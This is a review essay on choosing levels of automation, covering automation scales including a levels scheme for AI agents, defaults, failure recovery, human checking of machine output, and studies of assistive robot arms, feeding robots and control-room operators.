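# Choosing how much to automate: human preferences, machine performance and default settings

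## What an automation level is and what it means to choose one well

A phone keyboard can leave a misspelt word alone, underline it, show a replacement above the keys, or swap the replacement in as soon as the user hits the space bar. Each successive setting automates more of the correction. The last one, which many phones have on by default, may be maddening for someone who types in two languages, while someone with large thumbs may depend on it.

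Choosing one of these settings means choosing a level of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does and what it may do without asking, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. Pilots, plant operators, drivers and programmers face the same kind of choice with more at stake, though often a designer, an employer or a lawmaker has made it for them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have argued about how to make this choice since 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

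### Scales of automation

A list like Fitts's encourages designers to assign each task entirely to a human or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely steering underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, put ten steps between these extremes. Later authors reworded the steps, and the standard wording is roughly as follows.

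| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
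| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

Some steps between levels are larger than others. The step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one because it changes what happens when a distracted human doesn't respond. The system holds back at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6.

The ten steps mostly describe who decides. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. With automatic correction, the keyboard registers the taps, works out that "teh" is probably a mistake, picks "the", and inserts it. If it only underlines the word, it does nearly all of the first two stages and none of the last two.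 The model is based on the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A typist with automatic correction has to spend some time proofreading, which is a different skill from typing.

The newest of these scales is for AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to take actions such as searching the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names each of its five levels after the job left to the user, and illustrates them all with the same request, for a research report on generative AI.

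- **Operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request, and completes lines of code.
- **Collaborator.** User and agent share a plan and divide it up, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
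- **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. In the last case it issues an approval prompt, a request for the user's consent before an action.
- **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before every step, and a weak one may run unattended on a narrow job. This seems right. If capability set the level, there would be little to choose, because the level would rise as the technology improved. But their proposed test of an agent's level fits this claim badly. The tester first runs the agent with no help, assigns it the observer level if it passes, and otherwise adds human involvement until it does. This measures the agent's capability, since it finds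 the least help the agent needs to reach a given standard. A designer would want to know that before choosing a level.

Some practitioners have stopped using ordered levels of automation altogether. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that wrote rigid levels into their cockpit policies and later removed them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off in combinations that have no natural order, so "one level up" had no clear meaning. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects because he treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, and he wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A keyboard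 that corrects words automatically and restores the original with one tap comes close to achieving this.

These objections mean that a level describes a single function fairly well but a whole cockpit poorly. Sheridan, who helped invent the scale, doubts that it can become a science of design. In a comment reproduced in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he says he expects the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

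### Who sets the level

Designers have traditionally fixed the level before anyone uses the system, and *What to Automate* (2013) attributes much of automation's disappointing record on efficiency and safety to this practice. The alternative is adjustable autonomy, in which the level can change during use. It comes in two forms. In adaptable automation, the human changes the level, as when a user turns off automatic correction before writing in Welsh. In adaptive automation, the system changes it, as when the keyboard stops correcting a surname that the user has restored twice. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes a short history of the field that traces the origins of adaptive automation.

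An adjustable system needs a default, the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. Many people never choose. Some don't know the setting exists, some mean to change it but never do, and some take the default as the maker's advice. A well-known example of this default effect is workplace pensions, where far more employees save when the employer enrols them and lets them opt out than when they have to sign up. For users who keep the default, an adjustable system works like a fixed one whose automation level the designer chose.

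Defaults also make it harder to tell what people want. Researchers can ask people which automation level they would like (a stated preference) or observe which level they select in use (a revealed preference). Logs of people using the default look like evidence of a revealed preference, but those people may have kept the default only out of inertia.

### Three things a designer may aim at

A level can be a good choice by one standard and a poor one by another. For the keyboard, a designer might aim for the best machine performance, such as the share of mistakes the software corrects properly on its own. The designer might instead aim for the best joint performance, which is the result of human and machine together. That would be measured by how quickly people write their messages, including the time they lose undoing bad corrections, and how few errors remain in what they send. Or the designer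 might aim for the setting that users prefer. A better machine may not improve the result by all three standards.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they had to track, monitor and hit targets. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. Under partial automation, the pilot released the weapon. Both arrangements led to less tracking error than fully manual flight. But the pilots, who always did the monitoring themselves, responded faster on that task under partial automation than under full automation. Automating weapon release did not free their attention for the rest of their work. Twelve pilots in one simulation are thin evidence, but they are enough to show that the highest available level of automation need not be the best one for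 the human and machine together.

Preference diverges from both kinds of performance for several reasons, the simplest of which is effort. People will accept a slightly worse result from a machine that spares them a tedious job, and will refuse a slightly better one if the machine takes ten minutes to set up. The desire for control usually leads people to prefer less automation. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of theory in which having a say over one's own work supports motivation and health. Most of those theories treat more control as better without limit, but in Peter Warr's "vitamin model" too much control becomes harmful. Part of what people value in control is the sense of agency, the feeling that they cause what happens.

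Niehaus and colleagues also analysed a telephone survey of 6,153 German employees. The more often a worker's computer gave instructions, such as what to do next, the less say the worker reported over how to organise the work, how fast to do it and which approach to take, and the more repetitive the work was. The links were weak (standardised coefficients of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the survey doesn't show whether the instructions took away workers' control or whether firms put such systems into jobs that already had little. Computer instructions were not linked to signs of burnout, contrary to what most of the theories predict.

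The choice of level also depends on skill and responsibility. A person learning French may want to write a sentence the machine could have translated, for the practice, and Feng and colleagues give language practice as a reason to keep an agent at a lower level. A person who signs for the result may want to make the decision even when the machine would decide slightly better, because they will be held responsible if something goes wrong.

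Performance data can correct some of these preferences more than others. Accuracy scores don't measure what the learner wants, so they give her no reason to change her mind. But someone who keeps the level low because he expects to do the job better than the machine may be wrong, and performance data can show that.

### Routine work and rare failures

Forecasts of that sort are hard to make because the drawbacks of automation tend to appear late and all at once. A high level feels good on ordinary days, and people run into the drawbacks when the machine fails and somebody has to take over.

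The main evidence for this pattern is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), the meta-analysis found that more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer recovery after a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

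Onnasch's team pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Since few of the experiments reported effect sizes, the team ranked the conditions within each one and computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation, but −0.34 when the automation had failed and people had to do the task by hand again. The correlation was −0.24 for workload and −0.29 for situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the system). The trade-off was much sharper in the six experiments that went from machines that analyse information for a human to machines that choose the action. Six experiments are too few to give the exact figures much weight, but it makes sense that the trade-off sharpens there, because people who still choose each action have to keep up with the situation.

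NASA training slides describe problems that arise when people have to take over from automation. People may not notice that something is wrong because the machine has been so reliable that they stopped checking it. They may notice the problem but not understand it, because they have not been doing the task themselves and the machine does not show what it is doing or why. Or they may understand the problem but no longer have the skill to handle it. The slides give the examples of pilots who are out of practice at flying by hand and people who need to do long division when their calculator fails.

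Griffiths and colleagues show how much automation can impair people's ability to recover from its failures on one task. In their study, 204 students worked at a simulated air traffic control screen for three half-hour sessions. Thirty pairs of aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. For half of the students, the software highlighted pairs flying at the same height on converging paths, and the student judged whether they would really conflict and acted. For the other half, the software resolved the conflict itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. The software missed six of the thirty conflicts in both groups, and the students had to spot those unaided.

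Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts that the software had missed, but the share they fixed did not differ significantly between the groups. Students with the more automated version also raised fewer false alarms, though the comparison slightly favours them because the other students' software highlighted near misses as well as true conflicts. They clearly trusted their software more, although it failed exactly as often. If trust increases preference, as seems likely, people may come to like a high level of automation for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

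Two features of the design limit what can be concluded. First, a system that misses one conflict in five is far less reliable than anything an airport would use, and six failures in ninety minutes keep a person alert. Recovery might well be worse if the system failed once a year. Second, the participants were students, not controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning raise the same objection to the meta-analysis, since only four of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, awareness of the situation improved as automation increased.

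Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, took the argument further by testing expert operators in a full-scale simulator, and found no trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the effect, accept that result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* but deny that the experiment properly tested the trade-off. The fairest reading is that the trade-off is well established for novices on laboratory tasks but unresolved for experts on real ones.

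One popular remedy is to choose an intermediate level of automation, which Endsley and Kaber (1999) discuss in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* as a way to keep the operator involved. The meta-analysis supports this only partly, because each step up in automation seemed to make recovery somewhat worse, with no threshold below which the benefits came without this drawback. Its narrower recommendation is that humans keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters a great deal. A twelve-second delay is long when two aircraft are on converging paths, but the case for limiting automation is weak where recovery matters little, as with a misspelt word.

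Adaptive automation is meant to avoid the trade-off by lowering the level when the human is at risk of losing track of the task. To do this, it needs a way to detect the risk early. A person's performance drops only after the trouble has begun, and Griffiths and colleagues note that bodily signals such as heart rate come earlier but may not measure the right thing. They instead had the students rate their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust every three minutes. When a student's workload or fatigue rose above that student's own average, the student became less likely to fix the next missed conflict. In the group's previous study, which used the same simulation, students whose trust rose were slower to recover under high automation. The new study did not reproduce this result, and across both versions of the software combined, rising trust was associated with more conflicts fixed. The evidence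 from the two studies is therefore mixed on whether a system should lower the level of automation when trust rises.

### A human check as quality control

People check a machine's output item by item, passing or changing each one, far more often than they take over after a breakdown. This checking works like inspection on a production line.

Suppose the machine errs at a rate *e*. The check has a catch rate *c*, the share of the machine's errors that it stops, and a false override rate *f*, the share of the machine's correct outputs that it wrongly rejects. The errors that slip through make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all outputs. The check also adds errors of its own, by spoiling outputs that were right, and these make up (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

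final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 outputs. A checker catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. The checker works first with a machine that errs 5% of the time, then with one that errs 1% of the time.

| Per 10,000 outputs (invented numbers) | Machine errs 5% | Machine errs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the check | 500 | 100 |
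| Errors that slip through | 200 | 40 |
| Correct outputs spoilt by the check | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after the check | 390 (3.9%) | 238 (about 2.4%) |

The same person, working just as carefully, reduces the first machine's errors but more than doubles the second's. Checking helps only when it removes more errors than it adds, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. This is true when the machine's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 3.2% for this checker.

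The result assumes that a false override costs as much as the error the check was meant to stop, which often isn't true. When a bank clerk reviews payments that software has cleared, holding up a genuine payment for an hour is a nuisance, but letting a fraud through may cost thousands. If a missed error costs twenty times as much as a false override, then even with the 1% machine the check cuts the total cost roughly in half, from 2,000 units to 998, not counting the clerk's wages. Whether a human check is worth having therefore depends on the cost of each kind of error as well as on accuracy.

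The rates *c* and *f* also change. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate. People overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice when other evidence in front of them contradicts it. Suppose the invented checker grows used to a good machine and now catches 20% of its errors, while still overriding 2% of its correct outputs on a hunch. The break-even point rises from 3.2% to about 9%, and the check now harms even the machine that errs 5% of the time, raising its error rate to 5.9%. A checker who approves everything does no damage of this kind, because both rates fall to zero and the final error rate equals the machine's, but the check then adds only a delay and a signature. Feng and colleagues worry about this sort of rubber-stamping at their approver level. They also accept that a user's intervention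 can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

An organisation that relies on a human check would need to know its own *c* and *f*, and *c* gets harder to measure as the machine improves. A checker who sees 1,000 outputs a week from the 1% machine meets about ten errors, and her records don't show the ones she misses. One workable method, used in airport security, is to insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and count how many the screeners find.

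## Robot arms and feeding robots for people with motor impairments

People who cannot use their arms, for instance after a spinal cord injury in the neck, depend on someone else to hand them a cup or feed them. A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can do some of this work, but it is hard to steer. The robot's hand can move along three axes and turn about three axes, but a joystick can control only two or three of these movements at once, so the user has to keep switching modes. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, describe a man with access to such an arm who said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth.

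In experiments with assistive arms, automation saves effort and often time. It much less often makes people like the arm better, even though users with motor impairments seem to have good reason to want a high level of automation, since each command is laborious for them.

### How shared autonomy works

Several of the experiments use shared autonomy, in which a human and a computer steer the same arm at the same time. Many times a second, the software infers the user's goal, plans a movement towards it, and combines that movement with the user's command.

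Suppose a cup and a bowl stand on a table and the user pushes the joystick forward. To infer which one the user wants, the software assumes that people tend to take low-cost routes, where cost is roughly the time a movement takes. The push is therefore evidence for an object if it would be a sensible way to reach it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard form of this assumption, in which the joint probability of a path and a goal is proportional to exp(−cost). If the cost of the user's path is one unit higher as a route to the bowl than as a route to the cup, and the two objects were equally likely at the start, the cup is now about 2.7 times as likely as the bowl.

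The plan can be very simple. In the system that Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) built for *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, it is a straight line from the hand's present position to a point just in front of the object. The software then blends the two commands:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_robot

Here α is the level of automation for the steering, from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully automatic). Suppose the user's command is 10 cm per second straight ahead, but the cup is ahead and to the right, so the robot's command is 8 cm per second ahead and 6 cm per second to the right.

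- At α = 0.25, the hand moves 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5 cm per second ahead and 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to the right. This is about 9 degrees away from where the user is pushing.
- At α = 0.75, it moves 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5 ahead and 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 to the right, about 28 degrees away.

The straight line to the cup is 37 degrees away, so at the higher setting the robot does most of the aiming.

The software usually sets α itself, which makes this a form of adaptive automation. It raises α as its confidence about the goal increases. One measure of confidence, which Javdani and colleagues take from Dragan and Srinivasa, is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 20 cm and α equals confidence, then α is 0.25 when the hand is 15 cm from the cup and 0.75 when it is 5 cm away.

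Blending has two weaknesses. The average of two good commands can be a bad one. If the user steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, the blended command may steer straight into the vase. Blending also tends to help late, because the software waits until it has a confident guess. In a feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, it assisted only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start.

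At each moment, their alternative picks the movement with the lowest average remaining cost across all the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. If there are three bites of food on a plate, the robot can turn the fork downwards and move it towards the plate before it knows which bite the user wants, because those movements help with all three. This early assistance means the robot does a larger share of the work than it does with blending.

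### Faster arms that people did not like better

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports a pilot with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. Participants were randomly split into two groups and came in once a week for three weeks to fetch six household objects from two shelves with a robot arm. One group used automatic mode, in which the user clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm reached for and grasped it. The other group used manual mode and commanded every movement and rotation.

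The automatic group was faster and needed fewer commands. Afterwards, participants rated how the device affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem on a scale from −3 to +3. The automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19. Later authors have emphasized this pattern, but the gap in ratings is small compared with the standard deviation within the automatic group (0.67), and Kim and colleagues did not test it for significance. On self-esteem, the automatic group scored higher, 1.90 against 1.70. Each participant used only one mode, so the study could not show which mode people preferred after trying both.

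In the pilot's automatic group, needing more clicks was strongly correlated with lower satisfaction (−0.90), while in the manual group the correlation was weak (−0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. The pilot had so few participants that this is more a hypothesis than a finding, but other evidence supports it.

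The group's fuller account is *How autonomy impacts performance and satisfaction* (2012). Collier and colleagues report that users in that study spent significantly less effort with full automation, but mean satisfaction after three weeks was higher with manual control. According to Javdani and colleagues, completion times were indistinguishable. The higher satisfaction with manual control is easier to understand given that it took no longer.

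In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of shared autonomy in assistive robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2017) let users tune the assistance themselves. According to Collier and colleagues, users who had tried the best-performing setting still chose others. Their choices are stronger evidence of preference than satisfaction scores from a questionnaire, because they knew what they were turning down. They presumably wanted something that the performance measures left out.

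The two experiments by Javdani and colleagues suggest when people will accept more help. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with blending and once with early assistance. Early assistance was faster (p = 0.006) and took less joystick movement (p = 0.021). The participants noticed that it was faster, but they felt more in control with blending. Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (early assistance), which leans towards blending but was not statistically significant. One participant acknowledged that early assistance was faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

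The recorded movements help explain the split. Some who preferred early assistance had changed how they worked, letting the arm move and nudging it only to correct its aim. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which was taking a route to the object that they would not have chosen.

The second experiment used a harder task. Twenty-three able-bodied people had to line up a fork above a bite of food, using one joystick and a button that switched between three modes. They tried direct steering, blending, early assistance and full automation, five times each. They felt less in control with each increase in automation. Full automation was fastest, followed by early assistance, but blending was no faster than direct steering. More trials succeeded with early assistance than with direct steering or blending.

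In the feeding task, participants ranked early assistance above blending (p = 0.006), the reverse of the tendency in the grasping task. The obvious difference is that early help was more useful here, because the awkward part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning, before the system had a confident enough guess for blending to help. One user complained that "most of the hard work was done by me." People were more willing to give up some control when it spared them tedious work than when the task was easy anyway.

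On average, participants ranked full automation below direct steering, even though direct steering was much slower and more laborious. The difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, the fully automated arm also chose the bite. One participant called it the fastest and easiest method but objected that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." An arm that let users choose the marshmallow and then did everything else might have ranked higher.

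Javdani and colleagues also noticed that users blamed the algorithm more readily than themselves. Of the eight users who saw the fully automatic arm miss a bite, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the nineteen who missed at least once while steering directly, only two commented on their own performance. The others brought up the joystick, the viewing angle or a system that "seemed off". This fits the pattern in the Florida pilot, so an automatic arm may need to make fewer mistakes than its user to be as popular as direct control.

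### What the feeding study found

All the participants in that experiment could feed themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested ten people with mobility impairments, most of them with spinal cord injuries, who ate pieces of apple, strawberry and cantaloupe from a robot's fork. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot and answered the same kind of questions.

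The robot planned and carried out every arm movement, even in the version the study calls low autonomy. In that version, the user picked the fruit, chose between two ways of spearing it and two angles for bringing it to the mouth, and said when to approach. In each of three versions with partial autonomy, the robot took over one of these decisions: how to spear the fruit, when to approach, or how to deliver the bite. Each participant saw the low-autonomy version once and each partial version twice, the second time with a deliberate error from which the robot recovered after one attempt.

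The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the levels of automation, in person or online. On average, in-person participants leaned slightly towards low autonomy for daily use, though they agreed that it took more effort than the fully automatic robot they had used earlier. The online results didn't consistently favour low autonomy. On questions about attitude towards the robot, low autonomy scored 3.71 out of 5, below all three partial versions when those worked properly (3.93 to 4.14).

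Later papers describe this result less carefully. Collier and colleagues write that participants "tended to prefer" the versions that took more effort and gave them more control. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, list the study among works that show a preference for lower robot autonomy. The original abstract reports only that participants had no preference for partial over low autonomy. The feeding study is therefore evidence against the assumption that users want as much automation as possible, but it is poor evidence that they want less.

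The study's design, if anything, favoured low autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tuned the robot so that whichever action the user chose would work, and they introduced deliberate errors only in the partly automatic versions. Participants still did not clearly prefer low autonomy. Their indifference was reasonable, because partial autonomy took a decision away from them without reducing the effort they reported.

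Participants' comments on errors may be more useful to a designer. On average, they would tolerate failure in about 30% of attempts to pick up food and 25% of deliveries to the mouth. Nobody noticed the timing error, a five-second delay. Individual preferences also differed a good deal. A man paralysed from the neck down wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything else except the speed. Another participant thought automatic mode was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed after a failure.

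### Where the sense of agency comes from

When people turn down help that works, their sense of agency is one likely reason. According to a leading theory, the comparator model, people compare the outcome they expected from an action with what they observe, and feel less like the cause when the two don't match. In the example with the cup, the hand moves 9 degrees away from the user's push at α = 0.25 and 28 degrees away at α = 0.75, so the mismatch grows with the level of automation. Collier and colleagues propose this angle as a rough measure of one part of the sense of agency, which an arm could monitor during use.

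Twenty-four people from the general population, most of them under 25, tested the idea. Each participant grasped a small can of tomato paste at several values of α without knowing which, and rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As α rose, agency ratings fell and the arm's path got shorter. Across all ratings, higher agency was correlated with longer paths (0.52), but this adds little to the main result because α affects both and each person contributed several data points. The trade-off is not strict, since some grasps at high α combined a nearly ideal path with an agency score above neutral.

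Collier and colleagues then let participants set α themselves with a dial they could turn at any time. Participants made 192 attempts to grasp a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5. In 53.6% of attempts, the average setting stayed at or close to 0.5, and in two thirds of attempts, participants did not touch the dial after starting. The researchers suspect that the starting value biased the results and that adjusting the dial during the task was a burden. These problems are common with defaults, and they make it hard to conclude that 0.5 was the level people wanted.

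The settings at the two ends of the dial are easier to interpret, since people had to turn it to get there. The average setting was around 1 in 39 attempts (20.3%) and at 0 in only 4.7%. So when people moved to an extreme, they mostly chose the end with the lowest sense of agency. Even at α = 1 they kept some control, because the arm moved only while they held the joystick, which also set the speed. Five people with firm views could account for all 39 attempts. Still, this group does not seem to have valued agency above everything else.

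More automation doesn't always reduce the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) found that it rose with the level of automation until about 90% and then fell. An earlier experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura suggests a possible explanation. People in it credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew about the assistance. People who get the result they want more often with help may feel more strongly that they caused it. Collier asked only about the movement of the arm, where the robot's interference is easiest to feel. The ratings might have fallen less if she had asked participants whether they felt they had picked up the can.

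Whose decisions the machine carries out also matters. Yang and colleagues described four household robots to 21 adults aged 18 to 34, who imagined using each one and rated their sense of agency. The table shows the ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model.

| Robot | Acts on its own? | Who programs or steers it | Agency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | No | User | 3.4 |
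| Taught by the user's demonstrations | Yes | User | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered remotely by a professional | No | Outside operator | 1.4 |

The last two robots got about the same rating, although one acts on its own and a human controls the other the whole time. Involving an outsider lowered the user's sense of agency more than automation did. If the user trusted the outside operator, the last robot's rating rose to about 2.6. Users kept much more of their sense of agency with a robot they had taught than with one running the manufacturer's program, although both act on their own.

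The taught robot's agency rating of 2.5 is below neutral on the paper's stated scale of 1 to 5, so it preserved agency only in comparison with the fully autonomous robot. Participants were also told in the description that they could take over with a controller if they were unhappy with what the robot did, and some of the advantage may come from that option rather than from the teaching.

Yang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the robots for different chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail, the two robots that act on their own ranked highest. For playing a board game with an ill mother or feeding the dog, the robot that the user steers was most often the first choice. Some people liked the idea of a professional operating the robot because it resembled hiring a pet sitter. For fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, participants overwhelmingly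 wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

Participants thus wanted more control when the risk was higher, but having control might not reduce the risk. They had never steered the robot, and someone guiding the arm around a kitchen by remote control could well reach for the wrong jar. Some participants ranked the user-steered robot lower because they doubted their own ability to steer it.

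### Taking over in the middle of a meal

Real meals involve many small problems that don't arise in a laboratory: the plate shifts, the user coughs, or sunlight interferes with the camera. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues designed a feeding robot to handle such problems, described in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025). They worked with two men with quadriplegia, who helped design the robot and became co-authors.

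The user runs the robot from a web app. By default, the robot waits for the user's approval between the stages of a bite, but the user can set it to continue automatically at several of these points. The user can also pause the arm whenever it is moving, choose its next action, or steer it directly. This is adaptable automation with a low default that only the user can raise.

Five people with motor impairments and one of the two co-designers each used the feeding robot to eat a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. A typical bite took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The robot picked up the food on 65% to 88% of attempts. Even so, the users rated it above their caregivers for independence and for control over what they ate and when. Most studies compare a robot with a more manual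 one, but for most of these people the alternative was being fed by someone else. Even a highly automatic arm can give a person more control than that.

Ratings of the robot's usability ranged from A+ to F on a standard scale. The F came from a man who could sometimes feed himself using his own technique, which already did much of what the robot does. He thought the robot would help people who couldn't feed themselves.

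The co-designer then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. Nanavati and colleagues found that he took control mostly when the automation failed. In some lighting the robot could not locate his face reliably, and he did not want the fork coming near his eyes, so he steered it to his mouth himself. This took many commands until he worked out a resting position from which one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork to his mouth. When the fork kept missing the food, he let the robot move above the plate, paused it, and controlled the last part of the movement himself. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites automatically.

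He wanted to choose his food, the arm's positions and the moment to intervene, but he did not want to control everything. When the researchers showed him how the robot models the obstacles around it and discussed ways for him to adjust this model, he said, "Totally automate that. Just the thought of it makes my head hurt." A single setting for the level of automation would have suited him poorly, because he wanted high automation for some parts of the job and low automation for others.

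His preferences also changed with the time of day. He enjoyed the robot at dinner, when he had time and could watch television. Breakfast, when he wanted to work, felt rushed. He had hoped to eat while working, but the robot required his attention, and he types by dictation, which he cannot do with a full mouth. To work while eating, he needed more automation than the robot could offer. He also thought it would be reasonable for his caregivers to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up.

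### Small samples, short use and unreliable robots

Small samples, unreliable prototypes and sessions of only an hour or two each weaken some of these experiments' findings about what people want, but not others.

Small samples mainly undermine the null results and the small differences. A sample of ten is too small to show whether a gap of 0.19 on a six-point range is real, and the feeding study found no preference but can't rule out a modest one in either direction. The drop in felt control, however, was large enough to show up clearly in both of Javdani's experiments. Also, if the leanings across studies were due to chance alone, they would split evenly, but most favour more user control. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because authors tend to cite studies with surprising results, such as users turning down better automation.

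The effect of short trials on preferences is harder to assess. One participant in the grasping experiment disliked early assistance at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, which suggests that some resistance comes from unfamiliarity. However, practice also improves manual steering, and in the Florida studies satisfaction with manual control was still at least as high as with automatic control after three weeks. That was the longest trial covered here, and it consisted of weekly supervised sessions.

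The unreliability of the prototypes is probably the main reason these users wanted control. In the Florida pilot, the trend lines for satisfaction in the two groups met near the automatic mode's best performance, which suggests that people would have liked an arm that always worked that well about as much as they liked manual control. The man who used the feeding robot at home took over largely because its camera or aim had failed, and the participant in the earlier feeding study wanted a say only after a failure. More reliable robots should make a higher level of automation more popular with users like these.

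Reliability cannot explain why people in the grasping experiment felt less in control with the faster method, since both methods worked and each failed only twice. It also has no bearing on choices that belong to the user, such as which marshmallow to eat, because even a perfectly accurate arm can deliver one the user didn't want.

The choice of participants is a more serious problem than the three the sceptic raises. The clearest evidence on the sense of agency comes from the Javdani, Collier and Yang studies, whose participants were mostly able-bodied or young adults who didn't need an assistive arm. They can use a joystick with little effort, which leaves them free to care about control. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to disabled users, whose experience of agency may differ. In the feeding study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the participants with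 the most severe limitations, including the man who wanted to give a single command, found the robot more useful than the others did. None of these studies gave people with motor impairments both a dependable automatic arm and a usable manual one at home for long enough to find out which they would keep using.

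## Control rooms where operators choose the level or get advice in their own style

Users of assistive arms want help with movements they cannot make themselves, whereas control room operators can usually do all the parts of their job by hand, but not all of them at once. In process control, for example, an operator keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures and flows within limits, and finds and repairs faults. The automation might leave a fault entirely to her, suggest a diagnosis, or start the repair unless she stops it.

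One way to fit such automation to operators is to let them choose among these levels while they work. Gloria Calhoun, a US Air Force researcher, argues in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022) that the operator should set the level instead of the system. The usual reasons are that operators know things about the situation that sensors miss, and that a system that changes its own level can surprise them. But the argument depends on operators choosing the level well.

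Researchers in air traffic control have instead tried keeping the level of automation the same for all controllers and fitting the machine's solutions to how each one likes to work.

### Operators who pick a level and stay there

*How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments with 154 people, the largest set of data on how people switch between levels of automation. Participants ran a PC simulation of a complex work environment and could choose among as many as six levels. About 95% of them used one level for more than half the time. They strongly preferred intermediate levels to those near either end of the scale. Most switched rarely, and usually by a small step.

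This is a strong preference, since people who divided their time evenly among six levels would have spent 17% of it at each. Most of these operators also did little to raise the level when they were busy or lower it when things were quiet, although a common argument for adaptable automation is that operators will do this. A wide choice of levels may still be worth having because people differ, but it could then be offered once, during training, rather than throughout the shift.

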